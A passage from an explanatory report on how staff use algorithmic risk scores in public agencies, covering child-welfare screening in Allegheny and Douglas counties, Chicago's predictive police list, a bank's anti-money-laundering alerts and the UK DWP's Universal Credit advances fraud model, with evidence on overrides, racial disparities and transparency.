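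Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high, which lead to needless investigations of families. Below the top band, they investigated reports with overestimated scores about as often as reports with correct ones. They did somewhat better in the top band. Although screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop a report labeled "mandatory", staff dropped 34 percent of all such reports and 43 percent of those labeled by mistake. Their overrides were therefore better than random, unlike those of the judges in the lie-detection experiment, but the county still investigated more than half of the families labeled by mistake.

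These results count against simple automation bias. The software fault affected the data that went into the score, but the family's file remained correct and screeners could open it, so they did not have to notice the fault. If a mother had three earlier cases and the model counted none, the screener could still see all three. The Allegheny result shows that staff use independent information when they have it, but it can't be extended to cases in which the file itself is wrong.

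The fault also wasn't random. It mostly replaced real history with zeros, so it tended to lower the scores of families who had a history. These families differed from others with the same displayed score, and a screener might have chosen to investigate them even if she had never looked at the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the screeners had learned the job before the tool was introduced and knew how to read the raw records. Staff hired later might rely more on the score.

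### A tier that staff investigate by default

Allegheny County has since changed the rule for its highest tier. Investigating scores from 18 to 20 is now the default only if there is a child under 16 in the household, and the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number. Under a matching low-risk protocol, the default is to drop reports that score 1 to 12 if every child in the household is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default. The county's Department of Human Services cites an early study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the supposedly mandatory investigations, less than the third that De-Arteaga and colleagues found.

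The default changed whom the county investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports whose correct score put them in the top tier, staff investigated 58 percent before the tool existed and 71 percent afterwards. The overall share investigated stayed at about 45 percent, so staff were investigating fewer of the reports with low and moderate scores. After the county replaced the model in 2018, the overall share rose by about 2 points, mostly because of the default tier, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The department warns that it cannot fully separate this rise from policy changes made at the same time, or say what would have happened without the pandemic.

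The same difficulty affects *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), by two Stanford researchers under contract to the county. They compared about 31,000 children from before the tool with about 34,000 from after it, and counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if somebody reported the child again within 60 days. Accuracy rose when the county introduced the tool, but part of the gain then disappeared, faster for Black children than for white children. The county had also limited automatic home visits to children under four, instead of under seven, and given call screeners a larger part in the decision. Either change could have affected the results.

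Reports of abuse can serve as a comparison group because they must be investigated whatever the score, so a trend among them can't come from the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince later found that the county was opening 20 percent fewer cases after discretionary reports, but the number had fallen by a similar proportion after reports that had to be investigated. Without this comparison, the tool would have seemed to cause the fall.

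*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is the largest study of the tool's effect on racial disparity. It uses reports from 2010 to 2020, including both before-and-after records and the compulsory reports. About 13.5 percent of the county's people are Black, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child, and 6 points more likely when the two had the same score. After the tool came into use, the 11-point gap narrowed by 3.3 points. The gap in how often children entered foster care within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or roughly half.

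Most of the change was in the default tier. In their working paper, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) estimated that the gap among reports scoring 18 to 20 fell by 6 points, or 65 percent, and stayed lower. Across all reports, the gap narrowed sharply when the tool was introduced, then partly widened again. This suggests that a default has a more lasting effect than a number staff may ignore, which fits the fading effect in the morning and afternoon study.

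The gap between Black and white families narrowed in the top tier mainly because staff investigated more white families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations in this tier rose for both groups after the tool arrived, and slightly more for white children. A Black family with a high score was therefore no less likely than before to get a visit. Whether the narrower gap counts as progress depends on whether the visits help children.

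Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to answer this by counting probable mistakes, either investigations after which no child in the family entered foster care within six months or dropped reports after which a child did.

| Per 1,000 discretionary reports | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black children: investigated, no foster care | 428 | 412 |
| Black children: dropped, then foster care | 30 | 27 |
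| White children: investigated, no foster care | 370 | 356 |
| White children: dropped, then foster care | 15 | 12 |

Every figure fell, which is encouraging. In the default tier, however, staff investigated more families whose children did not enter foster care. The overall fall in such investigations came from families with lower scores. Foster care is also an imperfect test of who needed a visit, because an investigation may have led to help that kept a child at home, and that visit would appear as a mistake in the table. For compulsory reports, which the tool couldn't affect, the share of investigations not followed by foster care rose slightly over the same years, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement.

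The effect on the top tier has the same direction in every version of this study, but its size varies. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*, found no significant effect on the overall gap in investigations, but for scores of 19 and 20 they found a fall of 9.6 points, which would have almost eliminated the gap. The later versions use more years of data and a wider band of scores. The foster care result in the 2024 version depends partly on the comparison with compulsory reports, where it was significant only at the 0.1 level.

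Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they also helped to build the tool. That is no reason to dismiss their findings, but it makes other researchers' disagreements with them more important. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less between call screeners after the tool arrived, while Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency. Rittenhouse and colleagues included 29 screeners, some of whom may have handled as few as 20 calls in each period, so few that a large gap can easily arise by chance. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince required at least 350 reports per screener, which left only 11 screeners, probably too few to detect a change.

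### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department piloted the Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people whom a model rated at the highest risk of gun violence. The model used arrest records, particularly whether someone had been arrested alongside people who were later killed. The department gave the names to local commanders so that officers could step in before anyone was shot. This meant that the police who might arrest someone had the list, whereas in Allegheny County the people who visit a family don't know its score.

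Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). People had not been put on the list by chance, so the researchers matched them with others who had similar records but were not on it, and compared what happened to the two groups. People on the list were about as likely as their matches to become victims of a shooting or a homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The pilot had no detectable effect on the number of homicides in the city.

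The arrests have at least three possible explanations. The people on the list may have committed more shootings than their matches, in which case the model had captured a difference that the matching missed. Officers may have watched them more closely and so caught them more often. Or detectives may have gone to the list for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues, who also interviewed police leaders and sat in on meetings, thought some officers may have used the list for leads to close shooting cases. They found that commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names.

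The evidence for this last explanation is suggestive at best. Matching can account only for differences that appear in the records, and the department had listed these 426 people because they seemed more dangerous than everybody else. Arrests for shootings are also uncommon, so a difference between two groups of this size depends on a small number of cases. Even when the list led police to make an arrest, they may have arrested the right person.

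A preventive list is a bad place to look for suspects. The score estimated a person's risk of involvement in gun violence, not the likelihood that they had committed a particular shooting. Very few of the people killed in Chicago over the next year were on the list, though it may still have been far better than chance, since 426 residents picked at random, the same number as on the list, would probably have included nobody who was killed. But a detective who starts with those names will collect evidence about them and may never look at the person who fired the gun. Later versions of the model scored people partly on their own arrests, so an arrest prompted by the list could raise that person's next score.

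The department replied that it had already replaced the version Saunders and colleagues evaluated. It had also expanded the scoring from the original 426 people to almost 400,000 by 2017. Most of them could not have been in serious danger of shooting anybody or being shot.

The police stopped using the scores in November 2019. In January 2020, more than three years after the evaluation was published, the city's Office of Inspector General criticised the scores and tiers as unreliable and reported that the department had not properly trained the officers who used them. It also warned that the department may have attached penalties to arrests that never led to a conviction.

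## Transcripts, interviews and surveys

The Douglas County trial showed that scores had little effect, but a trial can't show why. Staff may already have agreed with the scores, or they may have read them and been unconvinced, and a county would respond differently in each case. To find out which, researchers have to listen to staff at work or ask them afterwards.

### What teams said when they saw a score

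Douglas County let researchers film the meetings in which teams of caseworkers decided which reports to investigate. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed the 41 of 52 recordings that were usable, covering 207 reports. Because of the trial, only some of these reports came with a score. The researchers grouped the caseworkers' remarks by theme, then tested whether scores and decisions were correlated.

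A team spent about 12 minutes on a report. It looked up the family's history, read the allegation and reached a view before opening the score. When the score matched the team's view, caseworkers said so and moved on, and nobody in these recordings questioned it.

Caseworkers questioned scores that differed from their own judgment. They objected that the tool relied too much on old cases or on a single factor such as alcohol, and that it left out the family's present circumstances. One team dropped a report that scored 19 because the county had already investigated the earlier concerns. Many of these objections were sound. The score did not take the new allegation into account, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could get a very low score.

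Other explanations were wrong. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model didn't use those records, although the team could see them. This mistake could be dangerous, because a team that thinks the score already includes a father's convictions may leave them out of its own assessment.

Teams changed a decision because of a high score only twice. In one case the child had cuts that might have been scratches, and the team had decided to drop the report. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker reminded the others that nobody had ruled out abuse. The other case was an allegation of sexual abuse involving a child who already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. Both times the score led people to reconsider a doubt already in the file, which is roughly how Grimon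 and Mills think the score helped in Larimer County.

If half of the 207 reports came with a score, two changes amount to about 2 percent of the decisions on scored reports. A trial could easily miss an effect that small. The transcripts also can't show whether either change made a child safer.

Eiermann and colleagues found no association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72) and took this as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. The transcripts are better evidence for that than the statistical test, because the test's margin of error is so wide that a score ten points higher could have raised the odds of an investigation by about 80 percent or cut them by about 60 percent.

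The order of events may explain part of the result. In Kunar's experiment with breast scans, people who searched before seeing the computer's marks relied on them less. Douglas County's teams also decided before seeing the score, so they already had a decision to defend. The Larimer teams saw the score in the middle of their discussion. The recordings also date from the tool's early months, when some staff admitted they hadn't read the training materials, and everybody knew researchers were watching.

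### What happens to a middle score

One Douglas County team couldn't decide whether a report justified an investigation, so it turned to the score, which was 8. A caseworker said this was probably close to how they were feeling. Another called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a third called middle scores "useless". The teams had to answer yes or no and could not defer. The screen also showed how often children with each score later went into foster care, but nobody in the recordings discussed those percentages.

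This is a reasonable way to treat a middle score on a single report, because if a family's history is about as worrying as that of most reported families, the decision should depend on the new allegation. But a middle score still carries information, and an agency that handles thousands of cases loses that information if its staff read "medium" as "don't know".

In the invented benefit agency, the medium tier contained more fraud than the high tier, and a medium-tier claim was two and a half times as likely to be fraudulent as the average claim. Caseworkers who ignore the medium label will treat these claims as they would have without a model, so the agency will benefit from its model only for claims in the highest and lowest tiers.

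A middle tier therefore needs its own action, short of a full investigation, such as a letter asking for one payslip. The agency also has to tie that action to the tier. The western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied offered an informal assessment but didn't tie it to any colour, and the colours made a clear difference only at the top. An agency with no specific action for medium cases might as well have two tiers.

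### How Allegheny's screeners work around the tool

Staff in Allegheny County had the same trouble with middle scores. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that call screeners and supervisors generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14. The researchers visited the hotline office twice and spent about 37.5 hours watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They saw the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

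These visits help to explain how staff caught so many wrong scores during the county's database fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues had guessed that staff were checking the score against facts the model lacked, and Kawakami and colleagues saw them do it. In one case the score seemed high mainly because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode it. Separated parents sometimes reported each other repeatedly, and each report could push the score up. In another case staff investigated despite a low score, because the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting the child and was missing from the tool's data.

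The county publishes documents about how the model works but tells its own staff little, for fear that they would enter data to get the score they wanted. So the staff experimented by guessing scores before opening them, sometimes with bets, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Many of their theories were right, for example that repeated reports and younger children raise the score. But they also believed that every extra person in a report raises it, when extra children lower it. Several thought that families on welfare scored higher, although the county had removed welfare records from the model in November 2018. A screener who discounts a poor family's score for that reason is adjusting for records the model no longer uses, and might drop a report that deserved a visit.

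Staff also felt pressure to agree with the tool. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the default for the highest scores. Nobody knew what rate was acceptable, and some staff said they sometimes followed the tool against their own judgement. An override required a written explanation, which staff found tedious. Those who used the explanation to criticise a score said they usually got a reply explaining why the score was right, and some had stopped trying. Staff thought they now disagreed with the tool less often than before.

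The county's records show agreement whether the score persuaded a screener or the screener wanted to avoid an argument. A researcher with only those records might conclude that staff had come to trust the tool, when some had given up on changing it.

Caseworkers who visit families sometimes complained to supervisors about needless investigations. They never see the score, so supervisors can't easily explain the visits to them. One supervisor dropped a report that scored 13, partly to spare caseworkers the work.

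Interviews can mislead too. One screener said that the score had never changed her recommendation. Then, while a researcher was watching, she saw a high score and changed a recommendation from "drop" to "investigate". She said she had to, though the score was below the level at which investigation was the default. This is a single case, but it shows why it is risky to rely on staff's own accounts that a score plays only a small part in their decisions.

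Interview findings also depend on who is interviewed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline's records, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. Seven of the 13 people whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had worked without the tool. Their scepticism may not be typical of newer staff, and the workforce may become less able to catch bad scores as these experienced workers leave.

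The same research group, GroupLens, also asked staff about race for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). According to the paper, following the tool alone from August 2016 to May 2018 would have meant investigating 68 percent of Black children and 50 percent of white children. Staff who had the tool but made their own decisions investigated 50 percent of Black children and 43 percent of white children. Most of the staff asked thought the tool gave families with long public agency records, which Black families more often have, scores that were too high. A few said they tried to reduce racial gaps, but most described the smaller gap as a side effect of looking at each family's whole situation.

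The GroupLens study found that staff with the tool treated Black and white children more alike than the tool alone would have. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool narrowed racial gaps compared with staff decisions before it arrived. Both findings can be true because the studies make different comparisons. The GroupLens comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the tool alone would have investigated far more children of both races. The staff's explanation also needs caution, because the researchers showed them the result before asking them to account for it.

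### A bank's money-laundering alerts

Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, found that people in different jobs at a European bank wanted different things from the same score. They conducted 23 interviews there between August 2020 and August 2021, with investigators, managers and the people who built and checked the model.

The bank ran its transactions through 70 to 100 fixed rules, which raised alerts for investigators. Across the industry, more than 90 percent of such alerts are false positives, so the bank built a model that gave alerts from the simpler rules a score from 1 to 100. In the first version it tested, the model automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' workload by about 20 percent. A separate team checked the closures.

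Investigators write down why they close an alert, but the model recorded only a number when it closed one. If an auditor later asked about a closed alert, or the same customer turned up in a bigger case, somebody had to reconstruct the reason or investigate the alert again. One of the bank's data scientists doubted that anyone could fully explain why the model closed one alert and kept another.

In the second version, the model labelled each alert high, medium or low, and investigators decided whether to close it. This shifted responsibility for the outcome from the developers, who understood the model best, to the investigators.

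The score was most useful to the capacity planners, often former investigators, who shared out alerts among the teams. They put the alerts with the highest scores first so that the bank could report suspicious customers to the authorities sooner. One planner said "Don't take it away" on hearing that the score might disappear from the screen.

Investigators were less sure. One said the priority label influenced them "quite a bit", though they had never looked closely at the numbers. Another thought a label suggesting that an alert would be closed might help some people and bias others. A planner worried that investigators would spend time "scratching their heads" over a high score if it came without reasons.

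The label is meant to make investigators look harder at high-priority alerts, and it does harm only if they also accept weaker evidence because an alert is labelled high, or stop early because it is labelled low. The second mistake would not show up in the bank's own statistics, because investigators who look less closely at low-priority alerts will find less in them, and the model's low scores will then seem correct.

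Gerlings and Constantiou report what people worried about, but they didn't measure how far the labels changed decisions or how much time people lost. The bank could measure both by hiding the label on a random half of its alerts and comparing the results.

One suggestion is to either remove the score from investigators' screens or add an explanation in terms that investigators use. If the score were removed, planners could still use it to order alerts. But an investigator who receives the riskiest alerts first can guess what the order means, so planners would also have to shuffle each batch. The case for explanations is weaker, because they slowed the online retailer's fraud analysts without improving their decisions.

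Unlike the Allegheny researchers, Gerlings and Constantiou found no distrust of the model among investigators or planners. The bank's tool removed dull work, while Allegheny's tool called into question decisions that staff considered their own expertise. *Implementing algorithmic decision making tools in child welfare*, which draws on interviews and focus groups, reports that at two other county agencies a person's role also affected how useful they found a screening tool.

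### People whose claims were reviewed

Agency records show how an investigation ended, but seldom what it was like for the person investigated. In Britain, the largest recent source of such experience is Targeted Case Review, which the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) set up in 2022 to check claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. It had reviewed more than a million claims by the end of March 2025, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), and DWP aimed to have 5,930 reviewing staff, including some from a private contractor.

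About 20 percent of the claims the department reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), so about four in five people reviewed had a correct claim. In *Targeted case reviews*, Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023) called for the highest standards of fair process. They argued that these standards serve the department as well as claimants, because the scheme needs them to keep its legitimacy.

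For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the scheme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review. They conclude that these accounts raise significant questions about whether the department can keep the process fair as it expands to millions of people, especially since similar programmes elsewhere have failed badly.

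The department says its staff help people provide the right evidence and work closely with vulnerable claimants, but it could not have fully tested this from its own data. *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, reports that in 2023 the department kept no figures on how long it took to contact people under review. Interviews with claimants are one of the few ways to learn about such delays.

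Twenty-two interviews are enough to find a common problem but too few to estimate how many people have it. If one in ten reviewed claimants has a particular difficulty, such as being unable to upload a document, a random sample of 22 would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one person with it. But if 11 of the 22 reported the difficulty, the true share could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. Interviewees are also volunteers, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. Those who never answered the department's letters are hard to find.

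These accounts also provide little evidence about trained classifiers. According to DWP's *TCR Update* (2022), the department first tested reviews on randomly chosen claims and then began using a set of risk rules to select claims. The interviews show how a review affects people, regardless of how the department selected their claims.

Complaints that reach politicians are even more selective, but they can show how bad the worst cases are. Stevens's *Risky business* describes an earlier DWP unit, the Risk Review Team, whose flags led to long suspensions of benefit. In January 2022 the MP Kate Osamor told Parliament that 29 of her constituents had lost their Universal Credit payments, one of them for 11 months, with almost no explanation beyond a suspicion of fraud. These constituents came to her because something had gone wrong, so their cases can't show how often the unit made mistakes.

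### What benefit recipients think of AI decisions

Surveys can reach far more people than interviews but usually ask about imaginary cases. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) ran three surveys, of 987 Americans, 1,462 people in Britain and another 800 Americans. In the first two, people read that an AI program would decide a benefit application some weeks faster than a public servant but would wrongly reject more people. They then rated their preference between the public servant and the AI on a scale from 0 to 100.

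On average, the American participants would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrong rejections for each week saved, and the British participants about 5. These rates are rough because participants read that the AI made, for example, "10% more" wrong rejections, which could mean ten more in every hundred applications or a tenth more than before.

| | United States, 987 people | Britain, 1,462 people |
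|---|---|---|
| Current claimants in the sample | 20% | 48% |
| How much less claimants favoured AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' support for AI | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| How far claimants underestimated non-claimants' support for AI | 4.8 points | 0.9 points |

Claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide, but only by about 6 points out of 100. Non-claimants misjudged claimants' views even in the British survey, where the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Having claimed benefits in the past or knowing a claimant made no detectable difference. British claimants guessed non-claimants' views almost exactly.

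These errors are small, but their shared direction matters for policy. If officials are like the non-claimants in the survey, they will tend to overestimate how comfortable claimants are with AI. An average of public opinion would also hide that claimants are less comfortable, because most of the public doesn't claim benefits.

The third survey asked people to choose between two AI programs with different speeds and error rates. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while both groups cared similarly about errors. Claimants may be reluctant because they care less about the speed that governments advertise. The results suggest that a greater fear of mistakes is not the main reason.

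The surveys were about AI that decides applications, not models that choose whom a person will investigate, and the questions didn't mention accusations of fraud. Somebody who dislikes being rejected by a machine might not mind one that picks files for a caseworker, or might mind it more, because being picked can suggest dishonesty and a rejection doesn't. Also, no respondent lost money as a result of an answer.

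In Britain, half of the participants also learned that a claimant could appeal to a public servant against the AI's decision. They believed this, but it did not significantly change their preferences. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary from the Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers work, says the information slightly increased trust, which is more than the results support. Britain's new rules on automated decisions rely heavily on a right to human review afterwards. The survey gives some reason to doubt that this right will reassure claimants. Whether it protects them depends on how many use it and how often the reviewer changes the result.

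## Audits of systems in use

Finding out whom a scoring system flagged, and how often it was right, requires an audit of its records. Interviews and surveys show what people think of the system. The agency that runs it holds the records, so everyone else has to work from what the agency chooses to publish.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the amount of their first payment, if they can't manage until it arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to make claimants attend an appointment in person so that staff could check their circumstances before paying. Since May 2022 it has instead used a classifier, alongside other fraud controls. The classifier, trained on the outcomes of past requests, estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. Staff review high-scoring requests before any money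 goes out. In 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £800 million.

Most of what the public knows about the model comes from two DWP documents, both titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*. One is a fairness assessment from July 2025, and the other is a December 2025 entry in the government's register of algorithms.

The staff who review a request don't see its score, and DWP doesn't tell them that a model sent it. Their queue also includes a control sample of randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low risk. They look at the available evidence and approve or decline each request. If they decline it, the claimant can ask again, and the main Universal Credit claim continues separately.

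Hiding the score prevents reviewers from simply following it, so an audit can use their decisions to test the score. Suppose a model can't detect fraud, so 10 in every 100 requests are fraudulent whether it rates them high or low. Reviewers who see and trust the ratings might catch all the fraud but also wrongly refuse another 20 of every 100 high-rated requests. They would then refuse 30 in 100 high-rated requests and 10 in 100 low-rated ones, so high-rated requests would seem three times as likely to be fraudulent.

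The main drawback of hiding the score is that reviewers get no hint of what looked wrong. The Dutch childcare officials could at least see that an application had scored high, though not why, and had to read the whole file. British reviewers can't see even that, so they can't give more time to a request with a 90 percent score than to one that barely crossed the threshold. In Larimer County, teams probably made better decisions because they could see a score that condensed years of family history. Somebody who has just claimed Universal Credit usually has a much shorter file, so reviewers probably lose less by not seeing the score. The control sample also delays some people whom nothing had marked as suspicious.

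The department's figures suggest that the delay is usually short. Half of the flagged requests that staff later approved took a day or less, while requests that no fraud control had picked out usually went through on the same day. But the median does not show how long the slowest cases took. It would still be one day if one flagged person in ten waited two weeks, and people who ask for an advance are often already short of money. The figure also leaves out honest people whose requests staff wrongly refused.

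### Three times better than chance

DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at identifying fraudulent requests than a random control group. The calculation behind this number is puzzling. The department combines equal numbers of randomly selected high-risk and low-risk requests into one sample. It then compares the share of high-risk requests that staff found fraudulent with the share in the combined sample.

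Half of that sample is itself high-risk, so the calculation as described can never give a ratio above 2. If staff refuse 30 percent of the high-risk requests and none of the low-risk ones, they refuse 15 percent of the sample, and the refusal rate for high-risk requests is twice the rate for the sample. Any refusals among the low-risk requests make the ratio smaller. DWP may have given the low-risk requests more weight because they are far more common in practice, which would be right, but the department doesn't mention doing so.

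Even if flagged requests are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average request, that is modest compared with the invented agency with three tiers, where a claim in the high tier was 15 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average claim. The department's other statistics also imply a rough upper limit on how often the flags are right. The department estimates that fraud and error took between nothing and £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances, or at most 7.5 percent. If fraudulent requests are about the average size, then at most 7.5 percent of all requests and 22 percent of flagged requests are fraudulent, so at least 78 percent of the people flagged would be honest.

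The model has also caught very little fraud. In a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), then the department's most senior official, put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. The National Audit Office gives £4.4 million, which is about £630 per refused request. If at most 22 percent of flags were right, staff must have reviewed and approved at least 25,000 other flagged requests to find those 7,000.

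Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* compared the 7,000 with the figure auditors reported in 2020, about 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. The department says the model helped to more than halve advances fraud. But its estimate for 2021–22, before the model went live, was already down to between £20 million and £85 million, on a wider definition. Since that range overlaps with the latest one, £0 to £60 million, the fraud may not have fallen at all while the model was in use. Schofield credited the department's controls as a whole with most of the improvement.

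These ranges are so wide because the department has no formal programme of random checks on advances, as Schofield told MPs, and infers the level of fraud from its wider statistics. It does already review randomly chosen requests from both the high-risk and the low-risk group. It could use these reviews to estimate the fraud directly if it weighted each group's results by the number of requests in that group, as researchers did with American tax audits. The department has not published the size of the sample, which may be too small for a precise estimate.

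### Who gets flagged

DWP's fairness assessment compares groups on how often the model referred their requests to staff and how often staff then refused them. A figure of 1 means the group's rate was the same as its comparison group's, and 2 means it was twice as high.

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Refused once referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
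| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, though staff refused the older group's flagged requests much less often. For people over 65 the ratio was 49 to 1, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

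Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be flagged, and staff refused flagged requests from both groups at practically the same rate. So the flags were about equally reliable for both groups, but staff were still much more likely to hold up an honest non-UK claimant's money for checks than an honest UK claimant's.

DWP treats a result as good if a group is flagged more often and refused more often, or less often on both counts. It concludes that the differences in flagging reflect differences in fraud. The test wrongly passes the results for couples. The model flagged couples only 17 percent less often than single claimants, while their flagged requests were 76 percent less likely to be refused. If staff refused 20 percent of flagged requests from single claimants, they would have refused about 5 percent of those from couples. That ratio is worse than the one for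 people aged 55 to 65, which DWP accepts is a problem. DWP would have identified the disparity for couples if it had compared the sizes of the gaps as well as their directions.

In the assessment, DWP could analyse only age among the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. It requires at least 70 percent of people to have answered its optional equality questions, and too few of those flagged had done so. The figures therefore do not show how the model treats women, disabled people or ethnic minorities. Data on reported illness and nationality cannot stand in for data on disability and race.

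DWP also warns that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. If many of them pretend to be single and 20 years old, the model will learn to suspect single 20-year-olds, and the real ones will face extra checks. This may well explain some of the gaps, and it means a high refusal rate for a group doesn't show that the group's real members cheat more. But it doesn't justify flagging a group whose requests usually turn out to be sound.

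DWP decided it was reasonable to keep using the model, and promised to retrain it and then repeat the analysis. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, was still relying on the July 2025 assessment. In September a parliamentary committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), about an assessment of the model's effectiveness.

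### When a refusal counts as a correct flag

All these comparisons rely on DWP counting a flag as correct if a member of staff refused the request. DWP describes such requests as "confirmed to be fraudulent", but a refusal is one official's decision about a loan. No court has found that the person lied, and an investigator may not have either.

Staff may refuse an honest person because she can't produce a document in time. If this happens more often to some groups, the model's flags on those groups will look more accurate than they are. Suppose the model flags 1,000 UK nationals, 200 of whom are committing fraud, and 1,000 foreign nationals, 150 of whom are. If staff refuse all of these fraudulent cases and also 50 honest foreign nationals whose papers they can't verify, the refusal rate is 20 percent in both groups. An audit that uses refusal rates to measure accuracy will find the model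 equally accurate for both, although it is less accurate for foreign nationals.

An audit may also count a correct flag as false if a skilled fraudster satisfies the reviewer. The model learns from past outcomes, so if those include the approvals and refusals that staff issue now, any habits the staff have will pass into the next version.

The department could find out fairly cheaply how much this matters. A second official who doesn't know the first decision could review a few hundred randomly chosen requests, with more time and with permission to telephone the claimant. The department could also count how many people got their money after asking again or appealing. Neither check would be perfect, but either would be more informative than the refusal rate alone.

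### What the department won't publish

The register entry gives the type of model DWP uses, but the department withheld information about the model's design, the data that went into it, how representative those data are, and how often staff use the model. It cited the law enforcement exemption in freedom of information law.

For years DWP published even less. In 2024 a minister said there were no plans to publish the results of trials because fraudsters could use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. Public Law Project, a legal charity, complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department had summarised a fairness analysis in its accounts without releasing the analysis itself. The charity then obtained an 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals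 bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, although the department had said it had no immediate concerns.

Campaigners want DWP to publish much more. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch says about a million people were scored in one year and accuses the department of going to court to keep its documents on data risks secret. Other bodies also publish too little. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* reported that by February 2026 only 11 of the roughly 125 entries in the government's register mentioned fraud.

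The department has a good reason to hide which facts raise a score, and by how much, because a fraudster could fill in the form accordingly. But its choice of what to publish is odd. Somebody planning a false claim can already read in the fairness assessment that the model flags people who report an illness about a third as often as others. The department hasn't published how many people the model flags or what share of them staff refuse, which would help a fraudster much less. Those numbers might encourage some people to make false claims if they showed that the model flags very few requests, but without them MPs can't know how many honest people are flagged for each fraud the model stops.

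In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates varied between protected groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and she gave none of the figures. Her answer is probably accurate if a review by staff before payment doesn't count as a fraud investigation. It was still unhelpful, because the department had told MPs about the 7,000 refusals only ten months earlier.

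An agency can instead show confidential material to a watchdog that agrees not to disclose it. The IMA examined the advances model this way after hearing concerns that it discriminated by nationality. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA visited the department and saw classified material, which assured it that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage and closed its inquiry.

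That conclusion is hard to accept on the published evidence. A model with no data on nationality can still flag foreigners more often, because other facts, such as a short work history in Britain, can stand in for it. DWP's figures show that the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. The IMA may have seen evidence that resolves this, perhaps separate figures for EU citizens, but nobody outside can check. A private inspection works best if the watchdog can publish its tests and results while keeping the model's inputs confidential.

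### Reviewing claims already in payment

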